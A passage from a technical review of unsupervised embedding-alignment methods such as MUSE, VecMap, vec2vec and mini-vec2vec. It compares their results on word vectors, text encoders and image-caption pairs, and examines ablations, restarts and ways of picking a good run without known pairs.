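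Giving every method the same refinement also removed parts of the other methods' designs. Hoshen and Wolf restart their method 500 times because it is sensitive to the starting point, but Hartmann and colleagues ran it without those restarts. VecMap normally refines with stochastic dictionary induction, which randomly drops part of the similarity table each time it extracts a dictionary. With that refinement, VecMap reached 47.6% on Estonian and 41.6% on Latvian, compared with 1.1% and 0.1% when the same start was followed by Procrustes. The start was therefore good enough to build on even though it matched almost no words. The same was true of Grave and colleagues' convex solutions.

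When Hartmann and colleagues also gave MUSE this refinement and picked the best of ten runs by a criterion that needs no dictionary, MUSE averaged 52.1% and VecMap 42.3%. Almost the whole gap comes from Vietnamese, where MUSE scored 54.3% and VecMap 0.3%. On the other five languages, MUSE averaged 51.7% and VecMap 50.7%.

The comparison also leaves out Grave and colleagues' method, according to the main text because the code was not public, and according to a footnote because the method performs far below the state of the art. Since all the embeddings came from fastText, the comparison does not show how any of the methods handles embeddings from two different algorithms.

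### Cluster matching on the vec2vec encoders

On text encoders, by contrast, Dar found that mini-vec2vec reached a top-1 accuracy between 0.96 and 1.00 on all 20 ordered pairs of the five encoders from the vec2vec experiments. The standard deviation over three runs rounded to zero on every pair. The published vec2vec scores for the same pairs range from 0.82 to 1.00. Each mini-vec2vec run used about 26,000 passages from each encoder and took under ten minutes on a CPU, whereas a vec2vec run takes at least a day on a GPU.

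After seeing the results, Dar adjusted one setting, using 30 clusters instead of 20 for the pair GTR and GTE because 20 often led to a worse solution. The worse solutions still had about 90% top-1 accuracy and an average rank of 5 to 10. When vec2vec fails on such a pair, it can end up at chance, as its untuned version did.

These results do not show that any method without a discriminator would have worked. Dar notes that Jha and colleagues tried several optimal-transport methods on the encoders, with help a real unpaired method would not have, and that these did no better than the most naive baseline. Schnaus and colleagues later tested the starting step alone. They compared several starts, using the same procedure to turn each rough match into a map, with no refinement afterwards. The table shows the FOSCTTM on GTR and GTE, and on an image encoder (DINOv2) paired with a language model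 (Qwen3) on COCO photographs and captions.

| Start | Two text encoders | Images and captions |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the principal axes | 0.503 | 0.265 |
| Matching sorted similarity lists, as in VecMap | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 items, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein on 1,024 items, uniform start | 0.527 | 0.316 |
| Cluster matching, mini-vec2vec with 20 clusters | 0.082 | 0.092 |
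| Cluster matching, GeoWarP | 0.000 | 0.076 |

On the text encoders, every start that does not use clusters scores at or near chance, although a nearly perfect orthogonal map exists. Some of these starts might still lead to the right map after refinement, as VecMap's did on Estonian. But the gap between success and failure in the table is large, and it depends on whether the method compares items or clusters, not on a discriminator.

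Clusters probably help for two reasons. First, the centre of a cluster is an average over hundreds of passages, so it hardly depends on which passages are in the sample, which matters when the two sides share no text. Second, there are few enough centres for a solver to match them almost perfectly. On a related benchmark, GeoWarP's solver found the provably best matching for problems of up to 40 items. With 30 clusters, replacing mini-vec2vec's solver with GeoWarP's reduced the FOSCTTM on the text encoders from 0.070 to 0.000.

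Repeating the clustering and matching also helps. With a single round, the FOSCTTM on the text encoders was 0.103 with a standard deviation of 0.201, which suggests that most runs succeeded and some failed badly. Averaging over 30 rounds reduced the FOSCTTM to 0.0003. That left almost no error for refinement to correct on this pair, but refinement lowered the FOSCTTM for images and captions from 0.076 to 0.020.

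In 2019 Hartmann and colleagues tried to help MUSE by starting W from the principal axes of the two clouds, but got worse results. On the two text encoders, matching the principal axes is also no better than chance for a method without a discriminator, so they probably tested a poor start, which may explain the result. No published run of MUSE or vec2vec appears to start from a cluster-matched map.

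### vec2vec's scores in a second laboratory

Schnaus and colleagues also compared vec2vec and mini-vec2vec with GeoWarP on ten ordered pairs of the same five encoders, using 250,000 passages per side and five random seeds. Averaged over pairs and seeds, the FOSCTTM was 0.409 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP.

The average for vec2vec hides a difference by backbone. On the three pairs among the BERT-based encoders, vec2vec scored 0.139, 0.286 and 0.310. On the seven pairs with different backbones, it scored between 0.407 and 0.529, with a mean of 0.480, which is nearly chance. Jha and colleagues had found the same difference in their own stability test.

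The scores on the shared backbone are nevertheless suspiciously low. For GTE to E5, the average of 0.286 means that at least three of the five runs were far from the right map, unless some did much worse than chance. Yet nearly all of Jha and colleagues' shared-backbone runs succeeded, and this pair needs no map, so vec2vec did worse on it in the later experiment than doing nothing would have. The later runs used a quarter of the million passages per side that Jha and colleagues trained on, and the set-up may have differed in other ways. Whatever the cause, 0.409 probably understates how well vec2vec performs when its developers run it.

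The gap to the other methods is too large for this to reverse the ranking. mini-vec2vec's worst pair had a FOSCTTM of 0.0024, and Dar had independently obtained similar results with a tenth of the data. For these encoders, the clouds contain enough information to find the map, and a method without a discriminator finds it nearly every time, so vec2vec's failures across backbones are due to the method.

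### Images and captions

Results are more mixed for pairs of image and text encoders, whose embedding spaces have only roughly similar shapes. On COCO, Yin and colleagues ran six earlier aligners on 21 encoder pairs with five seeds each, and counted a run as failed if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05. They then ran the same aligners on the pooled image and text spaces. Their own method, ConsensusAlign, pools the encoders and then runs Wasserstein Procrustes initialized from clusters.

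| Method | Discriminator | FOSCTTM, separate encoders | Failed runs of 105 | FOSCTTM, pooled encoders | Failed runs of 105, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | yes | 0.431 | 105 | 0.475 | 105 |
| vec2vec | yes | 0.478 | 105 | 0.436 | 105 |
| VecMap | no | 0.335 | 105 | 0.342 | 105 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, then Wasserstein Procrustes | no | 0.467 | 103 | 0.381 | 105 |
| mini-vec2vec | no | 0.230 | 102 | 0.107 | 94 |
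| Wasserstein Procrustes from a cluster start (GeoWarP) | no | 0.146 | 68 | 0.010 | 0 |

An orthogonal map fitted to the true pairs had a FOSCTTM of 0.004 and never failed, so a good map existed for every pair.

The table doesn't show whether methods with or without a discriminator are more reliable, because VecMap failed as often as MUSE. The two rows that include Wasserstein Procrustes are more informative. Both methods end with the same kind of refinement, but on the pooled spaces one fails in every run and the other in none. They differ mainly in how they start. This agrees with the results on text encoders and extends them to a case where the refinement was complete.

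Bad luck with the seeds cannot explain the adversarial scores for the separate encoders. If MUSE or vec2vec succeeded in one run in five, the chance of 105 failures in a row would be less than one in ten billion. Even a true success rate above about 3% is unlikely. No image had its own caption on the other side, so MUSE was far from the setting it was built for, because its dictionary step assumes that most words have a translation. vec2vec was designed for sides with no text in common, but it also failed.

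The pooled column is weaker evidence against the adversarial methods than its 105 failures suggest. With pooled spaces, each method needs only one search per seed, and the result applies to all 21 encoder pairs, so the 105 failures come from five runs of each method. A method with a one-in-five success rate would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

MUSE's five pooled runs also varied widely, with a mean FOSCTTM of 0.475 and a standard deviation of 0.249, so some must have scored well below 0.5 and others well above it. A score well above 0.5 means that the map systematically puts images far from their own captions, which could happen if it laid one cloud over the other with a main axis reversed. A discriminator has trouble detecting such a reversal when the cloud is nearly symmetric. vec2vec's runs stayed closer to chance, with a standard deviation of 0.073.

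Yin and colleagues' cut-off of 0.05 is strict, which affects mini-vec2vec most. Its average score on the pooled spaces was 0.107, so its 94 failures there have little in common with MUSE's 105. The scores for separate encoders are a useful check, because Yin and colleagues' averages for mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP nearly match those Schnaus and colleagues reported on the same kind of grid (0.230 against 0.223, and 0.146 against 0.154). Schnaus and colleagues likewise found vec2vec close to random matching on COCO.

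### Best runs, average runs and tuning

Part of the reversal between 2019 and 2026 comes from how researchers summarise their runs. A method might find the right map in one run out of five, about vec2vec's rate across backbones, and otherwise end at chance. Its best of 15 runs would be nearly perfect 96% of the time, but its average FOSCTTM over many runs would be 0.40. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several initialisations and got high scores, while Schnaus and colleagues averaged over seeds and got 0.409.

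Hartmann and colleagues also reported the best of ten runs, and the GAN led on that measure in 2019. It was level with VecMap's initialization in the number of successful runs. In the later experiments, mini-vec2vec matches or beats vec2vec's best runs on nearly every pair and is far ahead of its average run. The methods without a discriminator therefore improved on either measure, but the switch from best to average runs made the improvement look larger than it was.

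Whether to report the average over seeds or the best seed depends on whether anyone can recognise a good run without known pairs. In a comparison on brain scans, Schnaus and colleagues chose averages because they held that nobody can select the best seed without supervision. That is too strong as a general rule, since the cosine criterion in MUSE picked good runs in 2019. However, such a criterion is not guaranteed to work for encoders whose objective favours a wrong map.

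Tuning raises a similar problem. GeoWarP used the same settings in every experiment, and its developers found that larger values of all four settings generally helped, measuring this with true pairs on data that included GTR and GTE and one of the COCO combinations. Dar's change from 20 to 30 clusters also relied on known pairs. Both methods therefore had some help from known pairs, but they seem to need little, while adversarial methods seem to need much more, as vec2vec's collapse without tuning suggests. Yin and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and a MUSE or vec2vec run with settings chosen for word vectors or text encoders may perform far below its best on images and captions.

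The comparison is fair for someone who has to align two spaces without pairs, because that person could not tune the adversarial method either. It is less fair as evidence of why adversarial training fails. The 0.409 on text encoders and the 105 failures on COCO show how the adversarial methods perform when someone other than their developers runs them. On the text encoders, we also know from vec2vec's own best runs that a discriminator can find the map. Nobody has published a successful adversarial run of MUSE or vec2vec on the image and text encoders, so we cannot tell from the scores there whether the methods were badly tuned or could never work.

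## What added losses and repeated restarts show about the cause

Researchers have also tried to repair adversarial training instead of replacing it. If a repair works, whatever it changed was probably part of the problem. Adding a loss changes which maps score well, while restarting changes only random factors, such as the discriminator's initial weights. A more forgiving refinement step lowers the accuracy that the adversarial stage has to reach.

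### What the extra losses can and cannot rule out

Cycle consistency requires a second map. Alongside the forward map G from source to target, training learns a map F from target to source, and penalises the distance between each vector and the point it returns to after a round trip:

```
mean of ‖x − F(G(x))‖  +  mean of ‖y − G(F(y))‖
```

The cycle loss rules out collapse, since no F can undo a map that sends every word to the same point. But the loss is zero for every invertible G, as long as F is its inverse. In the four-cluster example, if G rotates the source a quarter turn too far and F rotates it back, the cycle loss is zero although every word lands in the wrong cluster. *Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation with Cycle Consistency* (Mohiuddin and Joty, 2019) adds the loss because infinitely many maps can match the target distribution, but the loss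 excludes only maps that are not invertible.

Methods with a cycle loss usually have a second discriminator, which compares F's output with real source vectors. In the ideal case this adds no information. Applying the same invertible map to two distributions does not change how well a classifier can separate them, so

```
JSD(target ‖ G(source)) = JSD(F(target) ‖ source)   whenever F = G⁻¹
```

Among cycle-consistent maps, the two adversarial losses therefore have the same value, and every trap and plateau stays where it was.

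The cycle loss can still help the search while G and F are not yet inverses of each other. If the adversarial loss is flat around G but not around F, the cycle loss pulls G towards the inverse of F. Training then has two chances of finding a gradient to follow instead of one, but if F is moving towards a bad local minimum, G will follow it. MUSE cannot benefit from this because its map W is orthogonal, so the transpose of W is already its inverse. A lack of cycle consistency therefore cannot explain MUSE's zero scores in 2018.

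Every rotation preserves dot products, so vec2vec's pairwise-similarity loss cannot distinguish the right rotation from a wrong one either. It can even favour a wrong map. In the earlier example with swapped variances, a map that may stretch the space can fit the target perfectly either by rescaling the two halves of the axes, which is the right map, or by swapping them. Both maps are invertible, so the cycle loss cannot distinguish them. The pairwise loss does not penalise the swap, which leaves all dot products unchanged. It does penalise the right map, which changes the dot product of two unrelated words by about 87, when such dot products are typically about 121 in size.

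### The ablation on word translation

Mohiuddin and Joty first train a linear autoencoder for each language, which turns each 300-dimensional word vector into a code of 350 numbers. They then learn maps in both directions between the two sets of codes, using MUSE's discriminator design, and add three things:

- The target language's encoder also trains to fool the discriminator.
- A cycle loss applies to the codes.
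- A reconstruction loss requires the decoder to recover the original word vector from a code that has made the round trip.

They removed these one after another, so each row of the table also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The figures are P@1 in per cent, and the averages cover both directions between English and each of Spanish, German and Italian.

| Version | English to Spanish | Italian to English | Average before refinement | Average after refinement |
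|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8 | 67.5 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Target encoder no longer adversarial | 70.5 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 78.7 |
| Reconstruction loss also removed | 70.1 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 78.6 |
| Cycle loss also removed | 66.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 78.0 |
| MUSE | 65.3 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 78.2 |

Removing the cycle loss lowered the score before refinement by 2.1 points on average, about twice as much as either of the other removals. Mohiuddin and Joty call the cycle loss the most influential component across all languages, but from Italian to English, removing it lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while removing the reconstruction loss lowered it by 1.4. The reconstruction loss also penalises a bad round trip, so removing it has little effect while the cycle loss remains. Removing the cycle loss first might have made the reconstruction loss look more important.

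After refinement, the five versions are within one point of each other. MUSE already finds the right map for these languages, so the ablation measures how precise a successful map is, and most of that precision comes from Procrustes. The gain before refinement could come from averaging, since G and F each have their own errors and pulling each towards the inverse of the other should cancel some of them.

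Fixing the failures means making training succeed more often, and the evidence that the additions do this is weaker. On a harder English–Spanish pair, with English CBOW vectors trained on web pages and Spanish ones trained on news, Mohiuddin and Joty's method converged in 4 of 10 runs. MUSE converged in 2 of 10 from English to Spanish and in none of 10 from Spanish to English. A difference as large as 4 against 2 would arise by chance almost a third of the time, and one as large as 4 against 0 about 4% of the time. From Malay to English, MUSE failed in all 10 runs, while the new method converged in most. So the additions probably do make training more reliable. But Mohiuddin and Joty ran the ablation only on easy pairs, so the improvement could come from the cycle loss, the autoencoders or the adversarial encoder.

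### vec2vec without its added losses

Removing either the cycle loss or the pairwise-similarity loss from vec2vec reduced its GTE-to-GTR accuracy to zero. Jha and colleagues also tried removing both losses together and removing the latent discriminators.

| Part removed | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank (chance is about 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| Pairwise-similarity loss | 0.00 | 4,197 |
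| Cycle loss | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| Both of these losses | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| Latent discriminators | 0.00 | 3,897 |

Removing both losses gave a better mean rank than removing either one. If each loss contributed separately, removing both should have given a worse rank. The paper's standard errors, about 9 ranks, measure variation between test passages, not between training runs, so the ranks of the failed versions may mostly reflect which wrong map each run ended in.

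How much the zeros mean depends on the number of runs behind each row. Jha and colleagues count 15 fully trained models besides the ten in their main results. Five of these involve CLIP, one uses a Qwen encoder, and four use smaller training sets. That leaves five models, one for each of the four removals and one for the untuned version. If each was a single attempt, and vec2vec succeeds across backbones about one time in five, there was a 41% chance that all four removals would fail even if the removed parts made no difference.

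The runs with smaller training sets used the same pair of encoders, and the three with 50,000, 100,000 and 500,000 GTE vectors all succeeded, with accuracies of 0.81, 0.85 and 0.92. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance of success, three single attempts would all succeed less than 1% of the time. Either Jha and colleagues kept the best of several initializations for these runs, as they did for their main results, or this pair succeeds more often than one time in five. In both cases, the four zeros are hard to explain by chance, provided the reduced versions had as many attempts as the others.

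If the zeros are real, they have different explanations. Without the cycle or pairwise loss, a flexible network can match the target distribution while mapping passages to the wrong vectors, and the discriminators cannot detect this. The missing loss therefore changes which maps score well, whereas removing the latent discriminators should hardly do so. The output adapters that reconstruct each encoder's own vectors also produce the translations into its space, so if the latent distributions match and the reconstruction is perfect, the translations have the right distribution. Conversely, matching outputs nearly imply matching latents. The latent discriminators are therefore close to redundant at a good solution, and training most likely fails without them because they help it reach one.

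This ablation has little bearing on MUSE, whose near-orthogonal W has both properties without any added loss. The ablation shows that a flexible map needs these properties, but MUSE has them and still fails to align embeddings trained with different algorithms, so they are not sufficient.

### Restarts

If one MUSE run succeeds and nine fail when all start from the identity matrix, the data must contain enough information to find the correct map, and training can reach it from that start. The nine failures are then search failures, and the simplest explanation is that the basin of convergence is small or hard to enter. One success does not prove that the correct map has the best score, since a run can converge to a local optimum that is not the global one.

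Hartmann and colleagues chose among their ten MUSE runs for each language by mean cosine similarity, the criterion MUSE already uses to decide when to stop training. They made this choice without a dictionary, and the chosen run's score equaled the best of the ten for every language. The choice was easy for Estonian, Latvian and Vietnamese because, according to their table, only one run in ten had worked. For Finnish and Turkish, there were eight or nine successful runs to choose from.

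The discriminator's loss was a poor guide to the best run. A high loss can mean that the clouds match well or that the discriminator has learned badly, and each restart trains its own discriminator. Even an ideal discriminator's loss would differ only slightly between the right map and a wrong one. In the four-cluster example, it is 0.693 at the right map and 0.628 in a false well. In 2017, Zhang, Liu and colleagues relied on sharp drops in the discriminator's accuracy, but they were choosing between moments of a single run, which uses the same discriminator throughout.

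Changing the refinement as well helped most for languages where MUSE rarely succeeded. With stochastic dictionary induction in place of plain Procrustes, the average P@1 of the chosen runs rose from 45.4% to 52.1%. Estonian gained 20 points and Latvian 11, which together account for about three quarters of the rise. The adversarial stage had apparently found rough maps for these languages that Procrustes could not make full use of. Hartmann and colleagues do not report whether the same refinement makes any of the failed runs succeed. If it does, the adversarial stage had come close to a usable map in some of those runs.

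MUSE's lead over VecMap with this refinement depends heavily on luck. If one run in ten succeeds, there is a 35% chance that ten new runs on Vietnamese would all fail, which would lower MUSE's average to about 43%, close to VecMap's 42.3%. The chance that Estonian, Latvian and Vietnamese would each produce a success again is only about 28%.

When every restart fails, the results reveal much less about the cause. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate up to about 26%, and a rate in that range could come from a small basin of attraction, a plateau, bad settings or an objective that favours a wrong map. Restarts help only if the basin is small or if runs occasionally escape the plateau. If the objective favours a wrong map, restarts can do harm, because choosing the run with the best score means choosing a wrong map with more confidence.

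Yin and colleagues tested restarts on Wasserstein Procrustes, which uses no discriminator. For each pair of image and text encoders, they replaced one long run with four shorter ones that took about the same total time, and kept the run with the highest objective. Failures fell only from 68 to 65 out of 105. Restarts helped more with some image encoders than with others. For DINOv2-B, whose space resembles the text spaces relatively closely, the mean FOSCTTM over three text encoders halved from 0.031 to 0.016. For iBOT-B, where the objective was usually higher for a wrong map than for a nearly right one, it changed little, from 0.425 to 0.417.

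A few known pairs also distinguish these two cases. Yin and colleagues gave Wasserstein Procrustes some true image–caption pairs, which it used to choose its starting map and in every later update. The table compares its FOSCTTM with that of plain Procrustes fitted to the known pairs alone, using the text encoder MPNet and averaging over three seeds.

| Known pairs | DINOv3-7B, with unpaired data | DINOv3-7B, known pairs only | iBOT-B, with unpaired data | iBOT-B, known pairs only |
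|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.138 | – | 0.454 | – |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.201 | 0.179 | 0.288 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0052 | 0.0227 | 0.0193 |

For DINOv3-7B, ten pairs were enough to guide the search toward the right map, and the unpaired data improved the map at every number of pairs tested. For iBOT-B, the map was still poor with ten pairs, and with 1,000 pairs, adding the unpaired data made it worse than Procrustes on the pairs alone. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if the unpaired objective pulls the map away from the right one.

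### Recognising a good run without pairs

Restarting training until it succeeds requires a way to recognize a successful run. Jha and colleagues report the best of several vec2vec initializations but don't say how they chose it. This matters for the attack they describe, because a thief with a stolen database has no true pairs for picking the best run.

Yin and colleagues propose checking a map against maps for other encoders. Suppose the candidate connects image encoder v to text encoder ℓ. All the image encoders process the same images and all the text encoders the same captions, so maps between other encoders can vote on the same question:

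1. Fit maps for the other pairs without supervision, and keep the 12 that use neither v nor ℓ.
2. Draw 5,000 images and 5,000 captions, score every combination with each of the 12 maps, and average the scores.
3. Find the best one-to-one matching under the averaged scores, and the best one under the candidate's own scores.
4. Count the share of images that both matchings give the same caption.

Two unrelated matchings would agree on about 0.02% of images. The idea is that correct maps resemble each other more than wrong maps do, because wrong maps tend to be wrong in different ways.

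Yin and colleagues tested this on 161 maps, of which 124 had failed. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed map scores worse than a randomly chosen successful one. It was 0.974 for agreement and 0.873 for the objective that Wasserstein Procrustes maximises. With a cut-off chosen on these same maps, agreement identified 108 of the 124 failures and wrongly flagged one of the 37 successful maps. With the same cut-off, it correctly classified all 75 maps between English and Chinese sentence encoders.

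But these AUROCs mix maps for different encoder pairs, which puts the objective at a disadvantage because its usual level differs between pairs. For choosing among restarts, the relevant comparison is between maps for the same pair. Six groups of such maps contained both successes and failures, and within them the objective separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 against 0.944 for agreement. Six groups is a small sample, but the result fits the success of Hartmann and colleagues' cosine criterion, which is closely related to the objective. Agreement seems more useful for deciding whether a pair has been aligned at all than for choosing its best run.

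Agreement also depends on which encoders vote. Several of them are variants of one model, such as DINOv2-B and DINOv2-G. When Yin and colleagues excluded voters from the same families as v and ℓ, the AUROC dropped to 0.798, lower than the objective's. Having fewer voters explains only part of the drop, because random subsets of the same size averaged 0.903. Related encoders may make similar mistakes, or encoders related to a good one may be better voters.

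The check cannot identify a correct map if most of the voting maps are wrong. On molecules and their descriptions, where every unpaired fit failed, maps fitted to true pairs matched the vote no better than random ones did. The check correctly flagged all 40 failed unpaired maps, but it also flagged the nine good paired maps.

All of these maps came from Wasserstein Procrustes, and there appears to be no published test of agreement on MUSE or vec2vec. Such a test is possible for word embeddings, since one can train several algorithms on each language's text. We then know which vectors represent the same word in each algorithm's embedding, so Procrustes can connect an English CBOW embedding to an English fastText one without a bilingual dictionary. One successful MUSE run between English and Spanish fastText would be enough to align the CBOW and GloVe vectors of both languages as well.

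Yin and colleagues tried this on images and captions, using the known correspondences to extend one pair's map to the whole grid. In 102 of 103 trials, the extended maps failed as a group exactly when the original map had failed. This method avoids adversarial training between different algorithms, but it passes on any mistake in the original map, so it needs a reliable way to recognise a good run.
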